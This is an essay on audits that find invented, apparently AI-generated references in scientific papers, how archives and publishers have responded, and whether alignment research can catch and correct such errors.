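Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in which an audit found fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's announcement *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. One of the audit's authors works at the university. Publishers had acted on about 45 of the 2,810 papers. Many probably didn't know the references were false until the audit found them, so the figure is better evidence that nobody noticed the errors than that publishers ignored complaints.

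In one of the affected papers, 18 of the 30 references were invented. According to the same announcement, other articles have already cited some of these nonexistent works, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care. Greenberg described a similar process, but these citations don't trace back to any experiment.

The count may be too high or too low. CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it identified may be real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that the published letter lacks considerable detail about its methods. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that, of about 125.6 million references in the papers, the audit verified only the 97.1 million with a digital identifier or a PubMed number. An invented reference may well have neither. A commenter on Retraction Watch claimed to have found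 more than 300 suspicious articles just by searching for references whose authors included both "Doe J" and "Smith J".

A second audit suggests that the problem is far larger. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv (preprints in computer science, mathematics and physics), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). They searched for each reference's title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Typing errors and obscure sources always leave some titles unmatched, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use.

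By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates a total and cannot identify which references are false.

The two audits' counts are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues estimate from a sample of one paper in ten that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone. Topaz's team found half as many in more than three years of papers from the same archive's open-access section. Topaz's team checked only references with identifiers, which may explain much of the gap, and false matches or a shifting baseline could also explain some of it. Both audits found a steep rise from the middle of 2024, so the upward trend is better established than the total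 number of invented references.

Zhao and colleagues also found that names credited in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher's profile. Those that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references. Invented references also credited people with male names 6.4 percentage points more often. The real references in the same papers leaned towards prominent researchers too. If models suggested some of those, their tendency to suggest famous work is already changing what people cite, and removing the invented references would not undo that change.

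Review before publication caught few of the errors. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, though checking references is not the moderators' main job. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions. Some of these references may have been to real but obscure works, which the preprint authors had no reason to remove.

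False references could also become harder to detect as they spread. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for publications that don't exist. Their procedure accepts a title as real if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference will pass if enough authors copy it. A researcher who looks up a suspicious title may also find an entry and stop searching.

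Two smaller audits examined fields closer to alignment. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it could not match, and the researchers checked those papers by hand. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share of papers with invented references reached 3.7%. This is a minimum, because the researchers searched only for references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences. They warn that an invented reference does not prove that AI wrote the paper, since an author may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

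In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and some of its details were verifiably false. At the main conference on computing education, they found 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

GPTZero has reported 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference where alignment researchers publish. The company sells a reference checker, so it benefits when conferences worry about invented references. Its software also wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine references in one of Shi and colleagues' tests. The count is believable given the ACL results, but it deserves less weight than an audit by researchers with no financial stake.

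### How archives and publishers have responded

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) think the number of AI-written reviews is itself a threat. Their paper, *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compares these reviews to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests. They collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 whose titles suggested a survey. The number rose every year, and more sharply around 2022 and 2023. They also found more than five reviews of one new software standard within about a month.

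One of their concerns resembles Greenberg's amplification. Surveys that are easy to find may be cited for convenience and then begin to cite one another, which would raise the standing of weak work while better papers go unnoticed. Their term for this is "literature poisoning". They also worry that researchers who see many surveys of a topic will assume that nothing remains to be done.

The evidence for poisoning is thin, because Lin and colleagues describe it as something that could happen but do not measure it. They compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that any two shared 60–70% of their references on average. But they had no comparable set of surveys known to be written by people, and careful authors covering a narrow topic might share just as many references. Their estimate of how many surveys involved AI also depends on a detector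 of AI-written text, and such detectors make mistakes.

In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. In 2026, arXiv adopted a policy on hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data end in August 2025, so they can't show whether either measure has worked.

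The rule on reviews should reduce the number posted, since peer review takes time and an author can no longer post a survey every week. It will probably do less to improve accuracy. Journals left in most of the invented references from bioRxiv preprints, and they are even less likely to notice when a review misdescribes a real paper. The rule also delays good reviews, which matters in a field where results about one generation of models can be out of date within a year. It does not apply to forum posts or company websites, where much writing about alignment appears.

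Publishers have also started to act. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are affected. PLOS is considering automatic screening of all submissions. Topaz's team wants publishers to screen older papers too, because better models won't fix references already in print.

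### Whether alignment research can correct itself

Alignment researchers have some advantages in catching errors over those in a large field such as medicine. The field is small enough that researchers have a good chance of reading a review that describes their work. Much of the discussion takes place on forums where anyone can object publicly, directly below the claim. The false titles in Arb Research's review came to light this way.

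Forums also make it easier to publish a negative result, since a researcher can post one in an afternoon without persuading a journal that it is interesting. In Nissen and colleagues' model, this raises the share of negative results that readers could see, but whether they see them depends on how they search. Suppose researchers post 60% of their negative results on forums. With the error rates used above, a person who reads all the posts would find that 29% of the results support the false claim, and her belief in it would tend to fall. If she relies on an AI tool that makes no false statements but finds only half of the negative posts, 45% of the results she sees will support the claim, and her belief will tend to rise.

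Comments from authors catch some errors more reliably than others. An author will notice if a review gets her detection rate wrong. She is less likely to object if it overstates how general her result is, because that error makes her work look better. A researcher who ran a failed replication and then left the field may not be there to point out that the review left it out. In a small field, a few laboratories may produce most of the influential papers on a question, so readers could mistake one group's view for independent agreement, as readers of the beta-amyloid papers could have.

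The scarcity of replications is a more serious weakness. If nobody repeats an experiment on lie detectors, no contrary results can expose a false claim about them, and a review that calls the question settled makes a repeat less likely. In medicine, treatments based on a false belief tend to disappoint, which eventually exposes the error. Alignment has no equally safe way to test its conclusions about future models, so researchers might discover an error only after a developer has relied on it.

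Corrections also fail to reach every copy of a claim. Fixing an entry in an online review does not change the notes, grant proposals and other reviews that have already used it. In an annual series, last year's edition may remain online with its mistakes, and a search tool may return it without any sign that a newer one exists. Zhao and colleagues found invented references in open-access papers, and they point out that developers often train language models on these same papers. A future model could then repeat an error even after the page it came from had been corrected.

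None of these studies traces a false belief about alignment to an AI-written review. Researchers could use Greenberg's method to look for one. They would choose a claim that the field once accepted and now considers false, collect every paper and forum post that stated it, and record what each document cited and how confidently it stated the claim. A literature of a few hundred documents, about the size of Greenberg's, would be manageable.

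A copied mistake would be the most useful clue that an error had spread from a review. If a review gave a detection rate that appears in none of its sources, and later authors repeated that exact figure, they probably took it from the review or from someone who had read it. To connect the mistake to AI, researchers would also need to know which reviews a language model had written, and authors do not always disclose this. A private summary would be even harder to trace, because people who relied on it might cite only the papers it mentioned.
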